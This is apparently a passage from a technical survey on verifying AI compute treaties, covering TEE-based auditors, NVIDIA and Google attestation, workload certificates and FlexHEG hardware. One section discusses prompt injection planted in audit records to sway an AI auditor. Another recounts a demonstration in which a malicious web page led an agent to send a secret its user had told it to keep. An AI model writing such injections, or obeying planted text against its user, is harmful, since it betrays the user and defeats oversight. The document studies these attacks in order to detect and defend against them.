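With the right papers, an audit of all five questions took 20 to 85 minutes and needed 23 to 54 small questions. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40 small questions, so they would not have fitted into one session limited to 40. The experiment did not test secrecy, because Rowstron's processor had no suitable TEE and the software only imitated one, and because the auditor sent what it read to a Gemini model on Google's servers.

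### Wrong verdicts and appeals

A prover wrongly accused of a violation needs a way to clear itself without opening its records to the verifier. The appeals procedure proposed for the auditor-in-a-box is based on the idea that some piece of context would explain every false alarm, and that the prover has a motive to produce it. The prover would have a fixed time to respond in one of two ways. It could make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error, and have the model check again. Or it could propose a second question whose answer would explain the first, such as whether a name the model took for a public figure's is the internal name of a product. The model would evaluate the appeal inside the TEE, using prompts that both sides have signed.

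A dishonest party could file one appeal after another until some small change silences the alarm. A public log therefore records every appeal, successful or not, and repeated failures would look suspicious. Because appeals can correct false alarms, the developers are willing to make the model more sensitive so that it misses fewer violations.

They expect the procedure to resolve almost any dispute, which seems optimistic. The fact that would clear the prover may not be in any record, or the prover may consider it too sensitive to submit even to a TEE. The public log also includes a short, model-written summary of each successful appeal, and this free text could leak information unless the output limit covers it too. Appeals do not correct missed violations, because the party that benefits from them will not report them.

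### Records written to mislead the model

The prover may have written the records itself and can include text meant to influence the verdict (prompt injection). Open weights make this easier because an adversary can practise on its own copy of the model, as Shumailov and colleagues also warn. Closed weights would make practice harder but would prevent the two sides from inspecting the model they rely on.

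The prototype's developers suggest naming several models in the Plan and having the TEE choose one at random for each audit. A misleading text would then have to work on all of them to be reliable, though this helps little if the models share weaknesses. Each side could also place its own secret filter in front of the model. The prover cannot practise against a filter it has never seen, so any misleading text it submits might be caught. Because the filters read private data, they must be unable to change anything or send out more than a few bits.

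Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text away from an auditor that has to read the files, and relies instead on having evidence of it afterwards. The prover would have to plant the text before the audit begins, and the signed chain would then prove that the auditor read it. The verifier can also use one of its questions to ask whether the files contain an attempt at manipulation. But only the prover can decrypt the full transcript. A court might order a company to hand it over, but if the prover is a government, a treaty would have to give the verifier the right to demand it.

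These defences do not help if the prover deletes the November training run from the log before hashing the files. The prototype's developers propose adding visits by a human evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the lab's systems, work out which questions matter and turn one of them into a recurring check that releases, say, one bit a week. On later visits, the evaluator would confirm that the check still receives the lab's real data and look for new questions to add.

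### Declaring what leaves the TEE

Some services cannot limit their output to a yes or no because their AI agents, like WhatsApp's web search, must send queries to outside companies. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare" for these services. Data derived from a user stays in the TEE unless the service first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why, in a log the user can read.

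Their system, CORDE, keeps the log in a second TEE. The first TEE submits an entry, waits for confirmation that the log has stored it, and only then sends the data. The log numbers each user's entries consecutively. When a user requests their entries, the log signs the latest number together with a nonce from the user, so the user can check that no entries are missing. The service provider could still try to write entries to one log and show the user another. To prevent this, the user checks at the start that the first TEE is tied to the key of the log the user will read.

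In a demonstration, a user gave an agent an invented secret, told the agent not to share it, and later asked for a café's opening hours. A malicious web page got the agent to send the secret to another address. The agent's reply mentioned only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request with the secret in it. The user could then ask the provider to investigate. A second agent found the cause from the saved conversation inside the TEE and sent the provider a report that left out the secret.

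Shiina and colleagues measured how logging affected an agent on 723 tasks that required outside services. The average time per task rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44 per cent, and all 13,402 outgoing requests matched an entry in the log. The agent completed only 13 per cent of the tasks, with or without the log.

In an audit, the prover could take the user's place and inspect every answer sent to the verifier, counting the bits itself instead of trusting the auditor to keep to the budget. Shiina and colleagues note that although each safety signal in OpenAI's service is limited, the total disclosed over repeated reviews remains an open issue. Their own system makes each disclosure visible but sets no limit on the total.

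The log also cannot stop a leak, and a declared message could contain a hidden code that the user does not recognize. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid such tricks because customers might later discover them and lose trust. A hostile government might accept that risk to get a valuable secret, so the prover would still need strict limits on what can leave the TEE.

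## NVIDIA's confidential computing: from one machine to a cluster

An auditor in a single TEE can read a month of logs, but those logs cover work done on many chips. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that frontier training runs span hundreds or thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). To find out what a cluster did that month, the verifier needs evidence about each accelerator and has to know that none has been left out. Ansari considers NVIDIA's confidential computing the most relevant existing technology for this because it puts a TEE on the accelerator itself.

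### What the GPU signs

A confidential virtual machine runs on a CPU and keeps its memory encrypted. A GPU has separate memory that the CPU does not manage, so a model would lose that protection once the virtual machine sent it to an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA therefore gives the GPU its own TEE and identity. According to NVIDIA, the factory fuses a private signing key into each chip, and no software, firmware or host system can read it.

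The exchange for one machine adds a few steps to ordinary attestation.

1. The CPU starts the confidential virtual machine and measures its software, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.
2. Software in the virtual machine asks each GPU for a signed report on its firmware and settings.
3. The software joins the GPU reports to the CPU's report and sends the bundle to a checker.
4. The checker verifies the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values. For the GPU, NVIDIA supplies these in a file called a reference integrity manifest.
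5. If everything matches, a program called a key broker sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the model.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that uses the key broker to let a company run a model on machines whose owner must not see the weights.

The GPU's report identifies the chip, its firmware and its settings, but not the work it is doing. The CPU's report identifies the software that gives the GPU its work. A verifier who wants to know about training therefore depends on the program in the virtual machine to log the work accurately. The GPU's report shows that a genuine chip in protected mode carried out that work.

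Two valid reports in one bundle also don't prove that the CPU and the GPU are in the same machine. A prover might pair the virtual machine's report with one from a GPU in another building, much as a relay attack pairs a valid report with the wrong server. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list this among the problems the industry has yet to solve. They want to bind separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay a report or substitute a part.

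### When the maker judges the evidence

NVIDIA runs an online checker, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which performs step 4 for the whole bundle. The company therefore makes the GPU, certifies its key, writes its firmware, sets the reference values and decides whether the evidence passes. A hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company may find this reassuring, since NVIDIA is independent of the cloud company. But if the Chinese government were checking a cluster in the United States, it would depend on one American company at almost every step. NVIDIA could deceive it by approving a machine that had failed, as Google could have done in the Gemini pilot.

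Verifiers can avoid the online service by checking a GPU's evidence on their own computers with the Local GPU Verifier, which NVIDIA lists among its attestation tools. A government would probably want to review that program or write a replacement, but it would still need NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. It could compare its copies with those of other customers, as with Apple's log, to detect a manifest made specially for one cluster.

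A local check would also accept any hidden function in NVIDIA's approved firmware, since the hash would match.

### Eight GPUs and the cost of protecting them

NVIDIA's confidential computing can now protect up to eight GPUs together. Several papers on AI governance state that it works for only one GPU at a time, an outdated claim that Ansari repeated in April 2026, citing earlier work by Petrie and colleagues. On the H100 and H200, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one confidential virtual machine contains eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and attestation covers the switches too. To save time, this mode leaves traffic unencrypted on NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs. The newer Blackwell machines, the HGX B200 and B300, also protect up to eight GPUs, and they encrypt NVLink traffic.

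Ansari's broader conclusion is better supported. Eight protected GPUs are enough to test or serve many models, but far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses.

NVIDIA advertises that protected inference runs at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. The figure comes from its own benchmark of July 2026, which used an HGX B300 machine with Intel TDX and Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights. Each request had a prompt of either 1,024 or 8,192 tokens and an output of 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256. Protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.0 to 7.5 per cent with the shorter prompts and by 1.0 to 3.6 per cent with the longer ones. The average reduction over all 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests is 3.9 per cent, so 96 per cent of normal speed would be a fairer summary.

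The losses come mainly from encryption, which adds a small delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work and slows the transfer of data between them. The delay matters less when the pieces of work are larger, which may explain why the losses were smaller for longer prompts. NVIDIA had modified two open-source programs, SGLang and FlashInfer, to recover some speed, so operators with older versions may see larger losses. The published table omits the wait for the first token, although NVIDIA lists it among the quantities it measured.

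Even so, protecting inference clearly adds little overhead. The two governments' limit concerns training, where machines constantly exchange data with each other, and NVIDIA's benchmark did not measure the overhead of protecting that traffic.

According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software, the operator must put every GPU on a host into protected mode, and a multi-GPU virtual machine must receive all of them. This restriction happens to help a verifier, because if the attested virtual machine holds all eight GPUs, the hidden second virtual machine that Gloria Z warns about has none to train on. But the owner can ignore the release notes, so the verifier should require eight different GPU identities in every bundle.

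### Racks of 72

NVIDIA's latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them, making it the first system with confidential computing across a whole rack. The verifier could then treat the rack as a single protected machine. Nertney and Gilson describe the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. They presented NVIDIA's solution for attestation across several nodes at a conference in June 2026.

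Production shipments of the racks began in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and brought NVIDIA almost $20 billion in revenue that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Amazon made the racks generally available to its cloud customers on 1 December, as Buck (2026) announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*.

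It is less clear whether anyone can use the rack-scale protection yet. In mid-2026, NVIDIA said the platform was designed for it, in a statement reproduced in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. In October, Google was still planning to bring it to its bare-metal machines, which customers rent whole, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026). ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* reports that Google will be among the first cloud companies to offer it, and gives a 72-GPU rack from the previous generation as an example. As of early December 2026, no cloud company seems to have announced that customers can switch it on. Companies that own their racks may already be using it.

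The size of the protected unit determines how many bundles a verifier has to collect from a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

| Protected unit | GPUs per bundle | Bundles for 10,000 GPUs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1 | 10,000 | Available |
| H100 or H200 machine | 8 | 1,250 | Available, without NVLink encryption |
| B200 or B300 machine | 8 | 1,250 | Available, with NVLink encryption |
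| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 139 | Racks shipped, but no sign of the protection in public clouds |

Larger units save work, but each false bundle then hides more GPUs. Two racks hold 144 GPUs, more than the one per cent of the cluster that Gloria Z considers enough for a dangerous secret training run.

### Google's TPU 8tx

On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a protected system that combines its existing accelerator chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), with AMD CPUs. AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The CPU checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Data remain encrypted in the CPU's memory and on the way to the TPU. AMD describes the protection during computation on the TPU as hardware isolation.

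Nobody outside Google can test these claims yet. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists the system as coming soon, without specifications, prices or a shipping date. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google has not published key security details and that its documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

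The main gain for verification is that NVIDIA would no longer be the only large maker of accelerators that can attest. But Google mostly runs TPUs in its own data centres. If it also certifies their identities, a verifier checking a Google cluster would have to trust Google, the prover, about the accelerators, and AMD would supply the only signature from outside Google. Google intends the 8tx for confidential inference and small training jobs. Its system for large-scale training, the TPU 8t, uses Google's own Axion processor, which is not on Google's list of processors for confidential virtual machines.

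### From 1,250 reports to one answer

If a cluster of eight-GPU Blackwell machines sends the verifier 1,250 bundles and all of them pass, the results show only that those machines started properly.

The verifier first needs an inventory. Gloria Z's one per cent is 100 GPUs, which would fit in 13 machines. A prover could set those 13 aside, submit bundles from the other 1,237 and declare a cluster of 9,896 GPUs. Every bundle would be genuine, so the verifier would need a count from another source, such as the maker's sales records or an inspector's visit, to notice the gap. Ansari describes a registry that would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, and rates it as feasible in the near term. Every GPU's key should then appear exactly once in each round of reports, and the prover would have to account for chips it had sold, scrapped or sent for repair.

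A small gap in the inventory matters more as chips get faster. Gloria Z's estimate of about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU. Tom's Hardware gives a rating 50 times as high for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, though for inference with 4-bit numbers. If a secret training run achieved a tenth of that rating, 100 Rubin GPUs would reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks.

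The verifier also needs to know which machines can exchange data. An inventoried machine might send accurate reports while working with undeclared ones, and NVIDIA's protection does not cover the network between applications, which have to set up their own secure channels. A key broker could check the 1,250 machines with one check each, whereas having them all check one another would take about 780,000 pairwise checks. The broker would give each machine the key to the cluster's encrypted network only after the machine had passed attestation, and machines without the key could not join. The prover must not be able to hand out that key on its own, so the broker would also have to run agreed code in a TEE. Undeclared machines could still form a separate cluster, which is why the inventory has to come first.

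Finally, the checks have to continue after start-up. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts, so it adds no delay to later requests. That suits a customer who decides only once whether to release a secret, but a treaty verifier would need repeated reports because the owner could change the software between checks.

With hourly reports, the cluster would send 30,000 bundles a day. A computer could easily check these, but people would have to deal with the exceptions. If one bundle in a thousand failed to arrive for innocent reasons, the verifier would face 30 alarms a day and could not send an inspector for each. NVIDIA's design does not address missing bundles, because it explicitly excludes operators who refuse to run a workload or who stop one.

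A new signature on an old measurement also gives little evidence of what the software has done since. Gloria Z suggests random challenges that only a GPU with the declared model in its memory could answer in time. A GPU that had switched to another job would have to reload the model first, so it would answer late. She presents this as an idea for further study. Before setting the deadline, a verifier would need to know how quickly a determined prover could swap models.

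### Who holds the maker's keys

All these checks depend on each certified key belonging to a real chip, but whoever controls the maker's certifying keys can sign reports for a GPU that does not exist. Neither a local verifier nor a fresh nonce would detect the forgery.

An inventory of keys that inspectors recorded on site gives some protection, because a certificate for an invented GPU will not match it. But the inventory fails if the maker kept copies of the private keys it put into the chips. Someone with a copy could answer for a listed GPU while the real one did something else.

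Gloria Z sees physical unclonable functions as the only way to avoid trusting the maker's handling of keys. The chip would derive its identity from small manufacturing differences, like those that Tee and Happel use to recognize GPUs, so there would be no factory key to copy. Ansari notes that the technique's security and practicality for chip identification need more research.

Permanent keys also pose a long-term risk. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners cannot update cryptography built into hardware. If mathematicians broke the signature method in a generation of GPUs, owners would have to replace the chips. A ten-year agreement would have to plan for that.

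### An owner who can open the machine

NVIDIA's threat model treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted, but vendors have designed confidential computing protections mainly against hostile software. The protections largely don't cover attacks by an owner with physical access to the chips, and researchers have shown that such access can defeat current versions. Gloria Z considers physical attacks relatively easy in a treaty setting, where the prover owns the building and has years to prepare.

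Cloud companies usually answer this concern with locked cages and cameras, which protect against a dishonest technician but not against a dishonest owner, who employs the guards and controls the cameras. In a treaty, the verifier's own people or equipment would have to watch the machines, and the prover would have to let them stay. Google faces a commercial version of the problem because it plans to let some customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres. According to TechRadar, a Google executive argues that the technology lowers the risk of physical operators reaching the data. NVIDIA's statement on Vera Rubin makes a stronger claim, presenting attestation as a way to ensure that the system is "tamper-proof".

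Ansari argues that treaty designers should ask for tamper evidence instead of tamper-proof chips. Anyone who opened a device would then leave a trace for inspectors to find, as with the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This standard is easier to meet, and inspectors would not have to examine every machine. If the owner has tampered with 13 of the 1,250 machines, inspectors who examine 100 at random have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 13, and examining 250 raises the chance to 95 per cent. These figures assume that tampering always leaves a mark and that the inspectors recognize it. A government that can open a chip may also be able to repair the seal, so the quality of the seal matters more than the size of the sample.

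Open designs address a different worry, that the maker built in a weakness. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust, the small circuit that holds a device's keys and measures the first software it runs. Both governments could check such a design for flaws, and Gloria Z points out that some open designs are already in commercial products, such as Chromebooks. But the root of trust is a tiny part of an accelerator like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. An open root of trust would not reveal a weakness elsewhere in the chip.

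A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could take sample chips apart and compare them with the design. Ansari cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose highest level includes such destructive tests, but the scheme's designers consider that level not yet feasible. Testing destroys the sample, so it gives only statistical assurance about the chips left in the racks.

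Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on hardware makers based in one country. NVIDIA's bundle carries signatures from two makers, because AMD or Intel signs for the CPU. But all three companies are American, and each signature covers a different part of the machine. Someone who can forge AMD's evidence can put a tampered program in charge of genuine GPUs, even if NVIDIA's signature is valid. A cross-check would need two makers to attest independently to the same fact.

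For the United States and China, that would probably mean putting a Chinese device next to the American one in every server. Cluster owners in each country would then have to worry about what the other country's device might send home.

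## Monitoring built into the cluster: workload certificates and guarantee processors

The government asking about November needs a record of what each chip computed, in addition to the GPUs' signed reports. Under one proposal, the chips' system software would keep that record and sign a certificate for every workload. Another proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a small separate processor beside each chip to monitor the data going in and out.

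### Four checks and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations. The prover lists its large clusters and the workloads it ran on them, and the verifier then has four things to establish:

- The declared workloads ran as the prover described them.
- Those workloads obeyed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
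- The prover has no large clusters that it left out.

If all four hold, no large workload broke the agreement. A prover that wants to cheat needs only one to fail, so it will cheat wherever the risk of detection is lowest. It could understate the size of November's training run, or declare a run above the limit and hope nobody checks the total. It could also fit a second run onto the same machines or train in another building.

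"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A much lower threshold would intrude on ordinary computing. A hundred high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so anyone policing clusters of a few dozen AI chips would also have to track gaming cards.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks without the others.

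| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | The chips log and certify their own work | Severe security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure activity from outside | Easier to add to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
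| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier | Ready to set up; results depend on the loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for contradictions | Has precedents; results depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already exists; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues describe readiness qualitatively and give no dates. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. They expect that a prover could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

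### A certificate for every workload

The certificates belong to the first layer and depend on secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with system software that lacks an approved signature.

1. The prover's chips start with system software that the verifier has accepted.
2. When the prover loads a workload, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations and network packets will hold the model's weights and data.
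3. The system software watches the job and logs what happens.
4. It signs a certificate linking the result, such as a trained model, to the code and data that produced it.
5. Later, the verifier tests logged data inside a TEE or on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the verifier supplies while the prover controls what information leaves the room. The tests could return as little as a pass or a fail.

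Step 3 is difficult because the prover could mislabel a file leaving the cluster, for example by hiding the weights of a forbidden model in what appears to be the output of a weather simulation. The system software therefore has to follow the data while the job runs. Training leaves some traces, since the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, but Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised models and data as an open problem.

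The prover might also delete a certificate it doesn't want the verifier to see. To make deletions detectable, each chip could number its certificates using a counter that can only increase, so that a missing certificate leaves a gap. Certificates could also record the computing time they cover, and the verifier could compare the total with the cluster's capacity. A stricter option is to have the chips slow down unless the verifier confirms receiving their certificates.

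A prover could switch the approved software off between checks. A hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without that software would expose this. The prover could also connect compliant chips to altered ones that exchange data without logging it, so the compliant chips would have to check their neighbours before working with them.

Simple versions of such records exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on records that show how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's method, keys in the CPU and GPU sign the software that the machine loads first, and another key signs the code and data loaded afterward. The signatures make a record hard to forge, but a developer can still run other software that keeps no record.

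The chips are the larger worry. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. They doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will withstand a determined state. If new firmware could not fix a flaw, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

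### What one per cent of a cluster can do

Suppose that every certificate is accurate but the prover keeps a fraction s of its N chips out of the record. If each chip performs r operations per second, the hidden chips reach a total of C operations in the time

t = C / (s · N · r).

If one per cent of a cluster of 10,000 GPUs is hidden, and each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. It reaches MIRI's strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs often achieve only about half of a chip's peak speed, so if 10¹⁵ is the peak, the hidden run would take about 231 days.

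The result depends heavily on the limit the two governments choose. The table compares limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a US executive order once required developers to report models above 10²⁶.

| Hidden part | GPUs | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 10,000 | 100 | 116 days | 32 years |
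| 5% of 10,000 | 500 | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 1% of 100,000 | 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 5% of 100,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 231 days |

A verifier that can account for 95 per cent of a 10,000-GPU cluster could enforce the higher limit for years but not the lower one for a month. The 100 GPUs in the first row are also far fewer than the "thousands" for which Baker and colleagues designed their checks. They think no scheme can enforce a fixed limit on computation indefinitely, because chips get faster and developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. In their view, verification would allow oversight of the most advanced models for long enough that societies could prepare defences.

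### Looking for the missing computation

To find work that the certificates omit, the verifier needs evidence from outside the chips' own software. Power readings are one possible source, but they do not translate directly into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues note that chips use anything from less than one per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical capacity, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it.

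The verifier could instead count the hours for which chips were active and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour · u),

where u is the share of peak speed that an efficient operator would reach. In November, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and u at 50 per cent, declared work of 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, all in runs below the limit, would explain every hour.

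But if the prover's engineers secretly reached 55 per cent, they would finish the declared work with about 650,000 GPU-hours to spare, enough for another 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the strict limit. The verifier could assume 60 per cent to be safe, but an honest prover that reached 50 per cent could then account for only 83 per cent of its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest provers to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. A dishonest prover could still pad its declarations by listing the same job twice or including calculations it never ran, so the verifier would also have to re-run samples of the declared work.

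Power readings can add detail, because different jobs draw power in different patterns and a sensor could compare the measured pattern with the one expected from the declared job. A single meter for the whole building would be too coarse. If each chip draws 1,200 watts, 100 hidden chips add 120 kilowatts to the 12 megawatts drawn by 10,000, an increase of 1 per cent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the cluster's speed varied by one to two per cent with the time of day, so normal variation can be as large as the increase from the hidden chips. A meter on each server would force the prover to disguise hidden work as the declared work of that server.

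Network traffic offers another clue because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. A tap on each server's connection could reveal a group of machines communicating when their declared jobs gave them no reason to. At 100 gigabytes per second, however, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so it could store only samples. Confidential computing also encrypts the traffic the tap is meant to read, so the prover would have to disclose keys to a protected analysis machine or leave the traffic unencrypted.

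A memory test checks for memory that could hold a hidden model. Baker and colleagues suggest sending a cluster enough random data to fill its memory and checking that it can return the data. The test needs a time limit, because otherwise the prover could store the data on a disk and keep its hidden model in memory.

An H100, for example, can read its 80 gigabytes of memory at about 3 terabytes per second, while its link to the wider network carries 128 gigabytes per second, according to Petrie and Aarne. Reading the whole memory therefore takes about 0.03 seconds, and fetching the same amount from elsewhere takes about 0.6. The verifier could send a nonce and demand a hash of the nonce and the entire memory within 0.1 seconds, assuming the chip can compute the hash fast enough. The verifier would also have to test all the GPUs in a machine together, because a neighbouring GPU could supply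 the data over NVLink in about 0.09 seconds. Gloria Z's timed challenges would interrupt honest work less, since they use the declared model instead of random data.

None of these tests covers chips in a building the verifier does not know about. To find those, the verifier needs a register like the one Ansari describes. Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips. NVIDIA was expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024. If 10,000 of those were missing, a verifier that asked to see 450 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The same chance would require a sample of about 4,500 if 1,000 were missing, or about 44,000 if 100 were missing. Chips sold before the register began would need to be traced afterwards.

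People working on a project may notice violations that instruments miss. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a violation. But a secret run on 100 chips needs far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the staff required for larger projects too.

### A processor beside each chip

FlexHEG began as an idea of David Dalrymple (davidad) at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Rowstron also works. Its main component is the guarantee processor, a small computer with a published design that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Ideally, all data and instructions pass through it. It can answer a verifier's questions and, if the parties want, block work that breaks a rule.

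This arrangement doesn't rely on the AI chip to report on itself, so the verifier could examine only the much simpler processor and not the chip's internals. To guard against a hidden weakness in that processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three from different manufacturers and using the majority result, though each extra device could also be used for sabotage.

To enforce the training limit, the processors would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, the final receipt adds up the total. The verifier may receive only the statement that

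X + Y + Z < L,

where L is the limit, and learn nothing else about the run. The processors must avoid counting the same work twice. They must also notice if the prover feeds in the results of earlier computation disguised as ordinary training data. To show that no forbidden run took place, the prover would combine the receipts for all its workloads and show that they account for the full capacity of its chips.

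An enclosure around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor protects them from the owner. The simplest version is only tamper-evident. A stronger version erases the signing keys when its sensors detect an intrusion and may also destroy the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. AI chips are awkward to seal because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and cooling air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. Enclosing a whole rack is easier, but then one failed part could force the owner to break the seal.

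The processor also needs to encrypt what leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent as much computing power as the chip itself has. Encrypting NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent, and encrypting all traffic to and from the chip's memory would take about 11 per cent. They guess that developers would normally tolerate an overhead of one or two per cent, or 5 per cent if regulations required it.

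*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) extends the idea from the chip to the whole data center. It proposes joining the existing attestations of CPUs, GPUs and network chips into one system and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. The cameras could show someone wheeling in an unlisted rack, which the listed machines' certificates would not reveal. Companies might pay for such a system to reassure customers and regulators, and governments could later use it for a treaty. Aarne's main practical point is that neither a law nor a treaty can require these features until someone writes precise standards for them.

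### Whose signatures change the rules

A guarantee processor runs firmware, so whoever can replace that firmware can decide what the AI chip may do. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the processor accept an update only if k of n agreed parties have signed it. Any k parties can then change the rules, and any n − k + 1 can block a change. With five states and k = 4, four states could impose a rule on the fifth, and any two could block a change. If the United States and China were the only parties, k would have to be 2, because otherwise either could change the rules alone.

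Blocking updates gives a state much more power if they are compulsory. In the 2024 design, a processor might stop its chip from working unless it received new firmware every three months or so. This would spread security fixes and new rules quickly, but a state could shut down its rival's data centres by withholding its signature. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip fall back permanently on a simple rule, such as a maximum cluster size. That would protect a university running small jobs, but a company in the middle of a frontier training run would still have to stop.

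The original plan was to prevent such abuse by restricting what future updates could contain. No update could have made the chips report to an authority, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* judges this infeasible for early versions, because the designers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to enforce, in firmware that nobody could later correct. Early devices would also need occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. The same report concludes that using the devices only for verification, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to preserve the plan's aims.

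The dispute over kill switches in NVIDIA's chips suggests that owners would still be wary. A fault in the tamper sensors could also destroy a working chip worth $30,000. In response, the designers propose to publish the hardware design and firmware, let owners compile the updates themselves, and ensure that the device sends nothing without the owner's permission. They would also keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

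Baker and colleagues propose a compromise for agreements that need some enforcement. A few of the prover's own chips would issue the licences that keep the others running, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from those licensing chips. The verifier would then know about each licence but could not refuse one. The prover could keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first set.

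### A few years, or eight

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues find that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres. They think states could do this within a few years if they made a serious effort, and their summary of what would then be possible assumes five years. One scheme they describe would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing secrets.

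Their conclusion deserves some weight because they deliberately assume difficult conditions. In their scenario, developers can train large models across many small data centres, better algorithms rapidly reduce the computation needed, and treaties may cover even secret military work. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, expecting only limited verification even after five years.

The estimates for FlexHEG suggest a longer wait if the processor has to be part of the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the previous generation useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers began in December 2026, older chips would drop out of frontier training between mid-2030 and late 2034. Those dates would be later if construction of new data centres slowed.

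Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030 may still be used for frontier work afterwards. The hardware was at an early stage when they wrote in April 2025. A prototype could take detailed power readings from outside a chip, which is far less than seeing all the chip's data. Funding was also small, with Baker and colleagues counting $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024.

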